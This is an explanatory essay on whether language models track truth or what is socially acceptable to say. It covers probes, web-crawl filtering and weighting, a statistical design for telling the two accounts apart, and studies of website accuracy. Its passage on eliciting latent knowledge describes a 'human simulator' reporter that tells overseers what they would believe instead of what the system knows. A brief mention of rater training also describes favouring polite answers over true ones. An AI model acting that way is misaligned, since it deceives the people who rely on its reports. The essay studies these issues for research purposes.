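# How Far Truth and Social Acceptability Coincide in Web Text, and Where They Diverge

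## The two explanations and how web pages become training text

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing, most of it from the web, to predict the next piece of text. These models often favour true claims over false ones. For example, they give "Paris is the capital of France" a higher probability than "Lyon is the capital of France", and they produce the right city when a user asks. The reason is disputed. A model could favour the Paris claim because it is true, or because writers can state it almost anywhere without anyone objecting. This example cannot show which explanation is right, because the claim is both true and socially acceptable.

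"Humans have five senses" is socially acceptable but inaccurate. Teachers and children's books repeat it and hardly anyone objects, yet people also sense balance, temperature and the position of their limbs. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell included a version of the sentence in a dataset of true and false statements for training a truth detector, as two philosophers note in *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A detector that learned only what people accept would do well on such a sentence.

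### Two accounts of the same behaviour

Truth-tracking is a model's tendency to treat true claims differently from false ones, in the text it produces or in how it scores them. It is a weaker condition than belief, for which *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Truth-tracking also differs from honesty. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, call a system honest if it states only what it believes and truthful if it states only what is true. An evaluator can check both truthfulness and truth-tracking by comparing statements with the world, without considering the system's beliefs.

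According to the success account, models track truth because doing so helps them succeed at the tasks they are trained on. *Still no lie detector for LLMs* argues for this with the example of an investor who cares only about returns but still forms accurate beliefs about companies, because her returns depend on them. A program that only predicts words may likewise do better if something inside it separates true claims from false ones. The paper leaves open whether models do track truth, since some settings put little pressure on anyone to be accurate.

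The acceptability account holds that models track what is acceptable to say in their training text, which is usually also true. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. According to the same post, a probe trained on labelled statements may learn to detect "commonly believed" or "found in many textbooks" instead of "true". When the philosophers tested probes on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", five of six scored worse than chance. Those probes had learned something that only correlated with truth in the training examples, but the experiment doesn't show whether it was acceptability.

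The two accounts make the same prediction for the Paris claim. For the five senses, the acceptability account predicts that a model will favour "five" in text that resembles a children's quiz and drop it in text that resembles a physiology paper. The success account predicts that the model will favour the true claim wherever truth helps with the task. On the quiz page the best prediction is "five", so even a model with a perfect internal record of the truth would write "five". Output on that page therefore cannot decide between the accounts. They differ more about internal scores, where the success account suggests that a distinction between true and false will persist when the audience changes. They also differ about tasks that reward only the correct answer.

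In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation between these two. They suggest that truthful writers share features, and that a model learns to infer what sort of writer produced a passage and to continue it accordingly. Which of the two explanations this is closer to depends on the features. If they are tone and source, the model is following the marks of respectable writing, but if the writers share only their accuracy, the model needs some ability to tell which claims are true.

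### What makes a claim acceptable

Social acceptability is the degree to which members of a community can state a claim to each other without correction, objection or penalty. It depends on the community, so a claim that passes without comment in a church newsletter may start an argument on a biology forum. One can measure it by collecting *n* occasions on which a member stated the claim to other members and counting the *k* that drew a correction, an objection or a penalty such as a deleted post. Acceptability is then 1 − *k*/*n*. Silence can also mean that nobody was reading, so a fair count needs a comparison with uncontroversial claims made in the same place. When people are afraid to state a claim, there are few occasions to count, and surveys have to replace observation.

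It is easy to mistake four other things for acceptability.

- **Majority belief.** Most guests at a wedding may think the marriage will fail, and none of them can say so in a toast.
- **Popularity.** People link to and share claims that outrage them, so a high count of links or shares may record objections.
- **Frequency in text.** Almost nobody writes that people have elbows, though nobody would object. Pages that debunk the Moon-landing hoax, meanwhile, repeat the claim they reject.
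- **Formal style.** A hoax can have the even tone of an encyclopaedia, and a true claim can come in slang with spelling mistakes.

Experiments on models involve the same confusions. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built three datasets in which truth is inversely related to another property that a probe might detect. Many existing probes depended strongly on whether a response complied with instructions, or on how likely the response was. Likelihood is closer to frequency than to acceptability or truth, so a probe that depends on likelihood supports neither explanation.

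Crossing truth with acceptability gives four cells.

| | Acceptable in the community | Unacceptable in the community |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | "Paris is the capital of France", in a geography class | "He had a conviction for fraud", among mourners at the man's funeral |
| **False** | "Humans have five senses", in a primary school | "The Moon landings were a hoax", among astronomers |

Claims in the top-left and bottom-right cells fit both accounts. The other two cells hold the divergence cases, which are claims that are acceptable but false, or true but unacceptable, in a given community. A polite falsehood is a false statement that spares feelings or follows good manners, such as praise for a present the speaker dislikes. A taboo fact is a true claim that people avoid because it is unwelcome or brings a penalty, like the conviction at the funeral. An outdated consensus is a claim that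 experts or the public once accepted but that later proved false. For example, doctors long blamed stomach ulcers on stress, until research showed that a bacterium causes most of them. A partisan claim is a factual claim that one political camp accepts and another rejects, such as that unemployment rose under a particular president. A state-promoted claim is one that people accept because a government backs it, as when Soviet authorities blamed Germany for the Katyn massacre, which their own secret police had carried out.

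### From crawl to training text

A claim on a web page reaches a model only if the page passes several rounds of selection. The first is the crawl, in which a program fetches and stores pages. Most developers who disclose their data use Common Crawl, a small American nonprofit whose archive goes back to 2008 and supplied more than 80% of the training text for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. For *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, Baack (2024) interviewed Common Crawl's director and main crawl engineer about how they choose pages. Since 2017, Common Crawl has relied on harmonic centrality, a score that rises with the number of links to a web domain from other domains. Direct links count more than links through intermediate sites. Common Crawl archives more pages from domains with higher scores.

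Scoring by links selects for a kind of popularity. A link from a critic adds as much to the score as a link from an admirer, and accuracy is not part of the calculation. The crawler's database held 25 billion addresses in August 2023. A monthly crawl fetches about three billion of them, roughly half of which have appeared in earlier crawls. Facebook and the New York Times block the crawler. The Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024) concludes that the archive is neither the entire web nor a representative sample of it. Any measure of acceptability from this text therefore describes mostly English-language, well-linked communities and misses much of the talk between friends on social media, where polite falsehoods are probably common.

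The best account of the later steps is *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers took 104 snapshots of Common Crawl and began with text extraction, which removes each page's code and keeps the readable words. Extraction can also remove context, so if a site labels its stories as satire only in its header, the extracted text may lack that label. Simple rules then removed spam, adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, garbled or repetitive pages, and non-English pages, reducing the number of documents from 252.6 billion to 38.8 billion.

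The next step removed duplicates. Deleting exact copies left 12.8 billion documents, and deleting near-copies left 9.8 billion. A last pass removed long passages that recurred across pages, about 14% of the remaining text, and left 9.7 billion documents. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) removed exact copies before filtering, which cut its crawl by more than three quarters, from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. Removing duplicates weakens the link between how often a claim appears online and how often it appears in the training text. It reduces a rumour that a thousand sites copied word for word to roughly one document, but keeps all thousand versions if people wrote them in their own words.

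Developers then filter the pages. A quality filter is a rule or classifier that keeps pages resembling text its designers judge good, and a toxicity filter removes pages judged rude, hateful, sexual or harmful. Neither definition includes truth, and none of the nine quality scores in Li and colleagues' system measures factual accuracy. Developers also use data that others have already filtered. *OPEN-1B* (2026) reports training on about 450 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), some 80% of them from the web, and relying on the quality filtering already done for earlier datasets.

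In the last step, mixing, developers decide how much of each kind of text to include. The *Olmo 3* team trained many small models on different mixtures, scored them on a set of test tasks and calculated which mixture would do best. That mixture gave much more weight to science and software. Within each topic, the team also repeated the pages their quality classifier rated highest, up to seven times, and discarded many of the lowest-rated. Web pages from Common Crawl made up 76.1% of the final mix, academic documents 13.6%, and Wikipedia with its sister site Wikibooks 0.04%. This kind of mixing gives correct answers some influence over the training text before the main model is trained, because the test tasks include knowledge questions and the developers choose text that helps with them.

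### What prediction rewards

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in this text. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible token, and the training procedure adjusts the model to reduce its loss:

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x*ₜ is the token that the writer used. A model lowers its loss by predicting what was written, whether or not it is true. Suppose that in some context 80 of 100 writers put "five" for the number of senses and 20 put a larger number, which is the true answer. The model's average loss is lowest, at about 0.72 bits, when it gives "five" a probability of 0.8. If it instead gave "five" a probability of 0.2 and the larger number 0.8, its average loss would be about 1.92 bits.

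Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) conclude from this objective, in *Are language models rational?*, that an internal state of a model at this stage is defective only if it makes the predictions worse, whereas a belief is defective if it is false. An inaccurate but simpler picture of the world might even improve the predictions. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test built around common misconceptions, is based on the related practical point that models trained to predict human text are likely to repeat falsehoods that people often state. Evans and colleagues give the example of GPT-3 repeating the claim that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck.

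Yet the objective can reward truth-tracking indirectly. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, start from the idea that false statements cluster, so that a page with one falsehood is likelier to contain another. In their simplified setting each training example makes two factual statements. With probability ρ both are correct, and otherwise both are filled in at random. A model that works out from the first statement which kind of example it is reading can predict the second one better. When the number of possible answers is large, the saving approaches

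*H*(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

which is one bit when half the examples are correct and about 0.08 bits when 99% are. Small transformer models trained at that 99% rate still developed an internal signal that separated correct statements from incorrect ones.

This gives the success account a working mechanism, but it has two weak points. First, the simplified setting is built so that the true answer is also the frequent one, so the experiment cannot distinguish tracking truth from tracking the majority. Second, the evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is indirect. Ravfogel and colleagues used news articles in which annotators had marked events as certainly true or certainly false, and found pairs of "certainly false" events in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance (0.0009 against 0.00044). Labels of this type record whether an article presents an event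 as having happened, so a correct report that a strike did not take place would count as mentioning a "false" event.

### Base models and post-training

A base model is a model after pretraining and before any further training on instructions, ratings or checked answers. The line between pretraining and further training is no longer clear, which makes it harder to use base models to study what web text alone teaches. The *Olmo 3* team followed the main pretraining run with a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens that included question-and-answer data and examples of instruction-following, and they count the result as a base model.

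Post-training is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. For Olmo 3 it had three parts: imitation of example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Post-training took about nine days for the largest model, compared with 47 days for everything before it. Hofweber and colleagues argue that the standard of correctness can change during post-training, because human raters can reward truthfulness directly. But raters can reward only what they believe is true, and a rater who learned at school that humans have five senses will mark "five" as correct. Ratings therefore also reward what is acceptable among the raters. Training on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a machine can check comes closer to rewarding truth alone.

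### Shares of documents and shares of claims

How often truth and acceptability diverge on the web is a question about claims, but most statistics on web text count documents or tokens. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a cleaned Common Crawl corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 formats. Personal blogs made up 22.9%, product pages 11.5%, news articles 9.0%, comment sections 8.3%, knowledge articles 3.6%, tutorials 3.6% and creative writing 1.9%. Much of this text asserts no checkable fact. Examples include a novel's descriptions of invented people, an advert's promise of the best pizza in town, an opinion column's view of what ought to happen, and a recipe's instruction to heat the oven. Such pages still contain checkable claims, such as a recipe's claim that searing meat seals in the juices, which is false but which few cooks will dispute.

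A genre's share of web text depends on whether we count documents, claims or tokens. Suppose a thousand pages divide in the proportions that Wettig and colleagues report, and that a knowledge article makes 40 checkable claims and a personal blog post five. The 229 blog posts outnumber the 36 knowledge articles by more than six to one but make fewer claims, 1,145 against 1,440. The choice between documents and tokens can matter too. In *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025), opinion accounts for 5.4% of the labels on English documents and informative description for 27.1%, a ratio of one to five. *Register Always Matters* (2025) lists 416 billion tokens of opinion and 695 billion of informational description, a ratio of three to five. Different counting rules may explain some of the gap between these ratios. Opinion documents may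 also be longer, since the category includes sermons.

Wettig and colleagues also label each page with only its most prominent format, so a news report and the readers' comments beneath it can share a label. If the report states a false figure and the first comment corrects it, the page contains both a claim that looks accepted and an objection to it, but counting documents does not capture either one.

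## Theory: when two explanations that usually agree can be told apart

An experiment can favour one explanation over another only where their predictions differ. Suppose two models are each asked to choose between a claim and its denial. The truth-tracker picks the true statement 90% of the time, and the acceptability-tracker picks, just as often, the statement that a named community accepts. When the question is about the capital of France, both pick Paris with probability 0.9, because that answer is both true and accepted. An experimenter who doesn't know which model is answering can't find out from claims of this kind, however many they test.

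The two explanations predict different responses when truth and social acceptability diverge. For example, if the claim is that humans have five senses and the community is a primary school, the truth-tracker rejects the claim with probability 0.9 and the acceptability-tracker with probability 0.1. A rejection therefore multiplies the odds in favor of the truth-tracker by nine, and an acceptance divides them by nine.

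### How many claims a test needs

Let *q* be the probability that each model follows its own target. A divergence case then yields, on average,

(2*q* − 1) ln(*q* / (1 − *q*))

nats of evidence (a nat is like a bit, but uses natural logarithms). With *q* = 0.9 this comes to 0.8 × 2.20, or 1.76 nats. Moving from even odds to 100 to 1 takes ln 100, or 4.61 nats, so the experimenter needs about 2.6 divergence cases on average. Three cases that all favour the truth-tracker give odds of 729 to 1. A real truth-tracker manages that only 73% of the time, though, and a single contrary answer among the three leaves the odds at 9 to 1.

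Most of the effort goes into finding claims on which the two explanations diverge. If 2% of claims diverge, an experimenter who picks claims at random needs about 131 claims, and if 0.1% diverge, about 2,600. Less reliable models require many more. At *q* = 0.6, each divergence case provides only 0.08 nats of evidence, so the test needs 57 such cases, or about 2,800 random claims at the 2% rate. It takes less effort to collect divergence cases on purpose, as *TruthfulQA* did with its 817 questions, but a hand-picked set can't show how common such cases are.

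Training has the same difficulty as testing. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates a closely related problem with an imaginary vault, where an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what the vault's camera will show. Its developers train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using cases simple enough for people to label. The reporter could be a "direct translator", which answers from the system's own picture of events, or a "human simulator", which gives the answer a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when a thief fools the camera so well that no viewer would notice. If the training set has no such case, both reporters have the same loss, and it is not obvious which one training would produce.

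Web text on which truth and acceptability agree does not determine which of the two a language model learns to follow. If the model ends up following one and not the other, the cause must be the training examples where the two diverge, or something about the network that makes one rule easier to learn.

### Wrong labels

So far the experimenter has known which claims are true. Suppose instead that 2% of the truth labels are wrong, at random, and that truth and acceptance diverge for 2% of 10,000 claims. Of the 200 claims that really diverge, 196 have correct labels and look divergent. But 196 of the other 9,800 claims also look divergent, because their labels are wrong and so disagree with what the community accepts, which means that half of the 392 apparent cases are labelling errors.

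Such errors lower a truth-tracker's score. It picks the labelled answer 90% of the time on the real cases but only 10% of the time on the errors, an average of 50%. The acceptability-tracker picks the labelled answer 10% of the time on both. The table repeats the calculation for other error rates, holding the share of claims that diverge at 2%.

| Wrong labels | Apparent divergences that are real | Truth-tracker picks labelled answer | Acceptability-tracker picks labelled answer | Apparent divergences needed for odds of 100 to 1 |
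|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 90% | 10% | 2.6 |
| 0.5% | 80% | 74% | 10% | 4 |
| 2% | 50% | 50% | 10% | 9 |
| 10% | 16% | 22% | 10% | 70 |

The last column assumes that the experimenter knows the error rate and allows for it. When 10% of labels are wrong, the truth-tracker picks the labelled answer in only 22% of apparent cases. An experimenter who trusts the labels expects 90%, and so will mistake the truth-tracker for an acceptability-tracker. On average, about four cases are enough to give odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the wrong explanation.

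Checking the labels a second time helps, and only the apparent divergences need it. If a second checker makes independent errors at the same 2% rate, about 192 real cases and four errors remain of the 392, so 98% of the remaining cases are real. But checkers' errors may not be independent. Two people who learned from similar schoolbooks will probably share the mistake about the five senses. This hides a real divergence rather than creating a false one, because the label now matches the accepted answer. Such mistakes are harmful in training because, as Christiano and colleagues point out, the learning process then favors the human simulator, which copies them.

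A correct label can also be a poor guide to what the model has learned. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "The city of Bissau is in Congo". We can check on a map that the sentence is false, but that doesn't tell us how a particular model classifies it. If a fact was absent from its training data, a model that otherwise tracks truth cannot track that fact, and may default to whatever most people say.

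### Acceptable to whom

Acceptability is relative to a community, so a supporter of the acceptability account can explain away almost any result. If a model rejects the claim that humans have five senses, perhaps it follows physiologists rather than schoolteachers. If it accepts that claim but rejects the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, perhaps it follows schoolteachers who read popular science. An account predicts nothing if, for any list of answers, its supporters can describe a community that would accept exactly those answers.

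An experimenter who names the communities in advance can calculate the penalty for picking the best-fitting one after seeing the answers. If the experimenter lists 50 communities and treats them as equally likely, the penalty is to divide the odds in favour of the chosen community by 50. This lowers the log odds by 3.9 nats, which about two more divergence cases would offset at *q* = 0.9.

There is some reason to take odd communities seriously, since models carry information about what particular people think. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) studied a way of training probes without truth labels. They added to each film review a randomly chosen opinion, positive or negative, from "Alice", an expert whom everyone copies. Probes on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, then predicted Alice's opinion but not whether the review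 itself was positive. Farquhar and colleagues concede that the probes may have detected only whether two words in the prompt matched. They still expect models to represent the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and superstitions, because doing so helps predict text on the internet.

The raters in post-training are another community whose standards of acceptability need to be considered. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that training on their ratings rewards the norms of conversation over the norms of knowledge. A finished assistant could therefore depart from what most web writers accept and still be following what its raters find acceptable.

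### Truth as a cause of acceptance

The claim that Paris is the capital of France is socially acceptable largely because it is true. If people wrote that the capital was Lyon, anyone who went there to find the French parliament would discover the error and correct it. Truth and acceptability are therefore not independent causes of what a model does, and evidence that a model follows one is often evidence that it follows the other.

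Experiments on persuasion support this. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people were more persuasive when they argued for the true answer, even if they had not believed it at the start. Persuaders who had first got the question wrong succeeded 57% of the time when they argued for the truth, compared with 55% for those who had got it right. Language models in the same experiment were not significantly more persuasive when they argued for the truth. In the conditions with model persuaders, the true answer was also always the one the model would have given to a neutral question, so those conditions can't separate the effect of truth from the effect of the model's default answer.

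If truth shapes what people accept, and acceptance shapes what they write, then most of what a base model can learn about the world comes through what people accept. Similarly, a woman who reads the time off a station clock tracks the time by tracking the clock. It makes little sense to ask which of the two she really tracks until the clock stops and no longer shows the right time.

Web text sometimes contains evidence for a truth that no community accepts. Suppose everyone in a town writes that its population is growing, while census tables elsewhere on the web show lower figures each decade. Nobody writes that the town is shrinking, but a model that has learned the tables could infer it. Such cases are especially informative because the model could not have copied the answer from any community. Cases where acceptance creates the truth cannot separate the two explanations. A banknote, for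 example, is worth ten pounds because people accept that it is, so truth and acceptance cannot diverge.

### Where labels of truth come from

A probe trained on labelled sentences learns to predict the label, and properties other than truth may predict it almost as well. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that researchers need labels they can trust, so they avoid debatable claims such as "France is hexagonal" or a prediction that a $15 minimum wage will raise unemployment. This leaves mostly claims on which informed people agree, and among these, "true" picks out nearly the same sentences as "true and socially acceptable to assert" or "accepted by the scientific community". Better datasets can rule out some of these alternatives, but Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that any dataset with reliable labels can rule out all of them.

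The labels come from people. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) describe researchers' working notion of truth as provisional, often socially constructed and probably full of their community's biases. If a statement counts as true because experts agree on it, a model that matches the labels may be tracking acceptability among experts.

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) shows how hard it is to tell such explanations apart. The researchers took four datasets of true and false statements, removed the few explicitly political examples, and trained reward models, which score answers, on each dataset using base models of three sizes. They then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. In 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset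 and model size, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average. The labels may reflect the outlook of the people who chose the facts, or true claims and left-leaning claims may have something in common. The reward models may also have learned accidental features of the datasets. Fulay and colleagues found that word patterns could explain the result for one dataset, which contained statements generated by other language models, but not for the other three.

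The objection is weaker than it first looks. Experts' agreement differs from wedding guests' agreement because experts can run tests that might prove them wrong. The truth of some claims can also be established without anyone's agreement. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest describing an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones, so that "The ball drawn is purple" has a probability of 0.4 by construction. Calculation can also supply cases where truth and social acceptability diverge. After five heads in a row, many gamblers will agree that tails is due, but the probability of tails with a fair coin is still one half.

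### Whether prediction rewards truth

The main case for the success account began as a reply to sceptics. Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", which stitch words together by probability without reference to meaning. Murray Shanahan argued that a system that only models word sequences cannot be sensitive to truth. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that this confuses a goal with the means to it, as their investor example illustrates. In decision theory, an ideal agent cares only about utility, a measure of how much it wants each outcome, but it still needs beliefs to choose well. Goldstein and Levinstein, in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, also deny that training a model to predict words implies that it has no representation of the world.

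Philosophers have made the same argument about animals. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau hold that true beliefs help creatures to act successfully, and W. V. Quine remarked that creatures whose generalisations are always wrong tend to die before they reproduce. But Levinstein and Herrmann acknowledge that the link between truth and success has exceptions. Rory Smead described situations in which evolution favours creatures that misperceive what they stand to gain, and in other models creatures sometimes do better by not learning from the environment at all.

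One of these exceptions comes up constantly for a predictor of web text, because it has to predict what people write, including their mistakes. Hofweber and colleagues allow two ways to make truth the standard for a model's internal states. One is the ratings used in post-training, and the other is "grounding", in which a model learns from images or other data besides text.

Information about what is true can still help a model predict some mistakes. A pupil who forgets to carry will write that 47 + 38 = 75, and a model that can do the sum correctly is better able to predict that answer. But a model can simply memorise the claim about five senses. Ravfogel and colleagues found signs that Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, uses information about truth to predict falsehoods. When two false sentences came before a factual statement, the model gave the correct ending about 4.5 times less probability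 than when true sentences came first. When the researchers then shifted the model's internal activity along the direction that separates true statements from false ones, the probability of the correct ending tended to rise again. The model therefore seems to have been using a truth-like signal in its predictions. The need to predict writers' mistakes explains why outputs are often false, but leaves open whether something inside the model separates true from false.

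### What a model tracks and why

The success account is partly about why a model came to track truth, while the acceptability account is mainly about what the model tracks. They are not strict opposites, and evidence about one question does not settle the other. A model could track acceptability because that lowers its prediction loss, which would be a kind of success. It could also track truth because raters who happened to be well informed approved of true answers.

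A high probe score is not enough to show what a model tracks. Levinstein and Herrmann adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for a pattern of activity to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use the pattern in its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. The intervention on Llama 3 bears on the second condition, because changing the signal changed the output, but it doesn't show why training produced the signal. To find that out, researchers have to change the training text or the reward and see whether the signal changes too.

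### Other properties that go with truth

Even if a test ruled out acceptability, it would not show that a model tracks truth. The model might instead track the reliability of sources, as in the explanation from Joshi and colleagues, in which it infers what sort of writer produced a passage. Reliability differs from truth when a careful encyclopaedia makes a mistake or a crank gets something right.

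Internal consistency is another candidate. True claims fit together, but so do the claims in a well-made hoax, and *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes an objective with no built-in preference for truth. Consistency also cannot identify truth inside a model. Take any property *P* of a sentence *x*, such as being commonly believed. For any probability function,

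Pr(*x* and *P*(*x*)) + Pr(not *x* or not *P*(*x*)) = 1

so a probe for "true and commonly believed" can obey this law of probability as exactly as a probe for "true". Farquhar and colleagues proved a more general result about the unlabelled method they studied, which checks that a statement and its denial receive probabilities adding up to one. Any yes-or-no feature of the questions, however arbitrary, can achieve the best possible score. When they ended half the prompts with "Banana" and half with "Shed", many of the probes learned to tell the two words apart.

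Frequency is the simplest explanation and the hardest to rule out, because training a model to predict text directly rewards it for matching how often claims appear. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the "truth" that earlier probing studies found in models as consistency with the majority of training examples. Testing frequency separately from acceptability requires rare but acceptable claims, like the one about elbows, and common but rejected ones, like the claim that the Moon landing was a hoax.

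### What a decisive test would need

The design mainly relies on varying truth and acceptability separately. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), a study of how language models influence each other's opinions, does this in a limited way. It used 15 facts, 15 common myths and 15 uncertain statements, on the reasoning that a model whose confidence drifts equally on facts and myths is not gathering evidence.

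Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, come closer to separating truth from acceptability. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past, including Darwin, and wrote several sets of 120 statements for each character. One set held statements that are false by today's knowledge but were accepted in the character's time, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. Another held false statements on matching topics that the character would also have rejected. Further sets held true statements that people at the time accepted and true statements that they rejected. Comparing the two false sets holds truth fixed while acceptability in a past community changes.

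Both properties seemed to matter. Under prompting and under training on in-character answers, a truth probe gave higher scores to falsehoods that the character would have believed than to other falsehoods, for all 15 characters. But belief did not outweigh truth. On a scale where the model's average false statement scores 0 and its average true statement scores 1, the believed falsehoods scored 0.43 after training on in-character answers, against 0.86 for truths that the period accepted. Sturgeon and colleagues note that their probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. A decisive test would have to rule out these alternatives by matching statements on frequency, source and consistency. Matching is more practical than crossing all five properties, which would give 32 combinations, many with very few statements. Matching on frequency requires a model whose training text can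 be inspected, such as Olmo 3.

The experimenter would also have to name the communities and measure what each accepts before seeing the model's answers. Truth labels should come from calculation, measurement or later events where possible, and the experimenter should check every apparent divergence a second time. The model should be able to give the true answer in at least one setting, so that the experimenter does not mistake ignorance for deference to the crowd. If models follow their targets only 60% of the time, the experimenter would need about 105 verified divergence cases to single out one community from a list of 50 at odds of 100 to 1.

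The test questions should separate a claim from the fact that someone makes it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose building this distinction into training data by recording most text as "someone claimed *x*", with the source and date, and treating *x* itself as an unknown whose probability the predictor must estimate. They specify what this conversion must achieve but do not provide a finished method for it. A test can use the same distinction without retraining a model, by asking it how likely *x* is and, separately, how likely members of each community are to say *x*. If the success account is right, the answer about *x* should stay the same when the community changes, and so should the internal signal behind it. To find out why the signal is there, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on texts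 that differ only in whether the accepted claims are true.

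## Measurements of the web: how often the claim most sites make is true

The number of claims a test needs depends on how often truth and acceptability diverge. The web studies that come closest to measuring this report how often the most common answer is right when websites disagree on a factual question. The most common answer can differ from the acceptable one, since writers rarely state obvious facts, such as that people have elbows. But it is a reasonable stand-in for the acceptable answer when many sites state a fact and few readers dispute it, as with a flight's departure time.

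### Share prices and flight times

Li, Dong and colleagues (2012), in *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, studied stocks and flights, two subjects on which they expected websites to be accurate because errors can do harm. On every weekday in July 2011 they collected 16 figures, such as the last price and the dividend, for 1,000 stocks from 55 websites. In December 2011 they collected six details, such as the departure time and gate, for 1,200 flights from 38 websites. They ignored differences of up to ten minutes in times and small differences in numbers.

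Even so, the sites gave more than one value for 70% of the items, where an item is one figure for one share or flight on one day. The rate was 83% for shares and 39% for flights. One site, StockSmart, had stopped updating at the start of June, and excluding it lowers the rate for shares to 63%.

To find out why the sites disagreed, the researchers checked 25 items of each kind by hand. Ambiguity caused nearly half of the disagreement. For example, some sites count a plane as departed when it leaves the gate and others when it takes off, so two sites can give different times and both be right. Another 20% came from stale data, as when a site still showed a departure time for a cancelled flight. The remaining 30% seemed to be plain mistakes. For example, FlightAware listed American Airlines flight 119 as arriving at 8:33 pm, more than an hour before its scheduled time of 9:40 pm. Plain mistakes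 caused over half of the disagreement about flights but only about a tenth of the disagreement about shares.

Only 70% of the correct values appeared on more than half of the sites that covered the item. For over 10% of the correct values, a single wrong value appeared on at least as many sites. The most common value was still correct for 90.8% of items about shares and 86.4% of items about flights.

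The more sites agreed on a value, the more often it was right. When more than half of the sites agreed on a figure for a stock, it was right 98% of the time. When only about 40% of sites supported the leading figure, it was right 84% of the time, and at about 10% support it was right 43% of the time. Majorities were less reliable for flights. A value that more than half of the sites gave was right 88% of the time, but when the majority was between 50% and 60%, it was right only half the time.

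The result for flights is more trustworthy because the correct answers came from the airlines' own websites. For shares, the researchers determined the correct answers by a vote among five popular financial sites that were also in the sample. The 90.8% therefore partly measures how often a large group of websites agrees with a smaller group inside it. Bloomberg, one of the five, matched the vote only 83% of the time, perhaps because it defines some figures differently.

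### Copies that look like agreement

The average flight site was right on 80% of items, and a typical item appeared on about 12 sites. If 11 sites were each right 80% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority of them would be right almost 99% of the time. The actual figure was 86%, which suggests that the sites shared many of their mistakes.

Copying explains a good part of why the most common value was sometimes wrong. Li and colleagues found five groups of flight sites, 16 of the 38 in all, whose members showed the same data. Some sites, for instance, embedded another site's search form or redirected queries to it. The accuracy of these groups ranged from 53% to 93%. When the original site had a wrong time, every site in the group repeated it, so the wrong time could become the most common value. When the researchers kept only one site from each group, the most common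 value was right on 92.7% of flight items, which eliminated nearly half of the errors. For shares the improvement was smaller, from 90.8% to 92.3%, because most of the copying sites used the same fairly accurate supplier.

*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava) gives a small example with five websites that list the employers of five computer scientists. The first site is right about all five. The third is wrong about three, and the fourth and fifth copy from it, adding a few errors of their own. A majority vote gives the wrong employer for three of the scientists. Without the two copying sites, the vote is right about four and tied on the fifth.

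Shared mistakes are much stronger evidence of copying than shared truths, so copying can often be detected without knowing how a site got its data. Two sites that both name George Washington as the first American president may be unrelated. But if both wrongly name Benjamin Franklin as the second, as in an example from a talk by Srivastava, very probably one copied from the other or both copied from a third.

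The argument can be put in numbers. Suppose each site is wrong with probability ε when it works independently, and there are *n* equally likely wrong answers. Two independent sites give the same wrong answer with probability

ε² / *n*

and the same right answer with probability (1 − ε)². Now suppose instead that one site copies each answer from the other with probability *c*. The probability of a shared wrong answer becomes

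*c*ε + (1 − *c*)ε² / *n*

With ε = 0.2, *n* = 10 and *c* = 0.8, a shared wrong answer has a probability of 0.4% if the sites are independent and 16% if one copies the other. Each shared mistake therefore multiplies the odds of copying by about 40. A shared right answer has a probability of 64% without copying and 77% with it, so it multiplies the odds by only 1.2.

Using this requires knowing which answers are wrong, which in turn requires knowing which sites copied. The method of Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava alternates between estimating the two until the results stop changing. On the flight data, a later version that also accounted for each site's accuracy found the right value for 94.3% of items.

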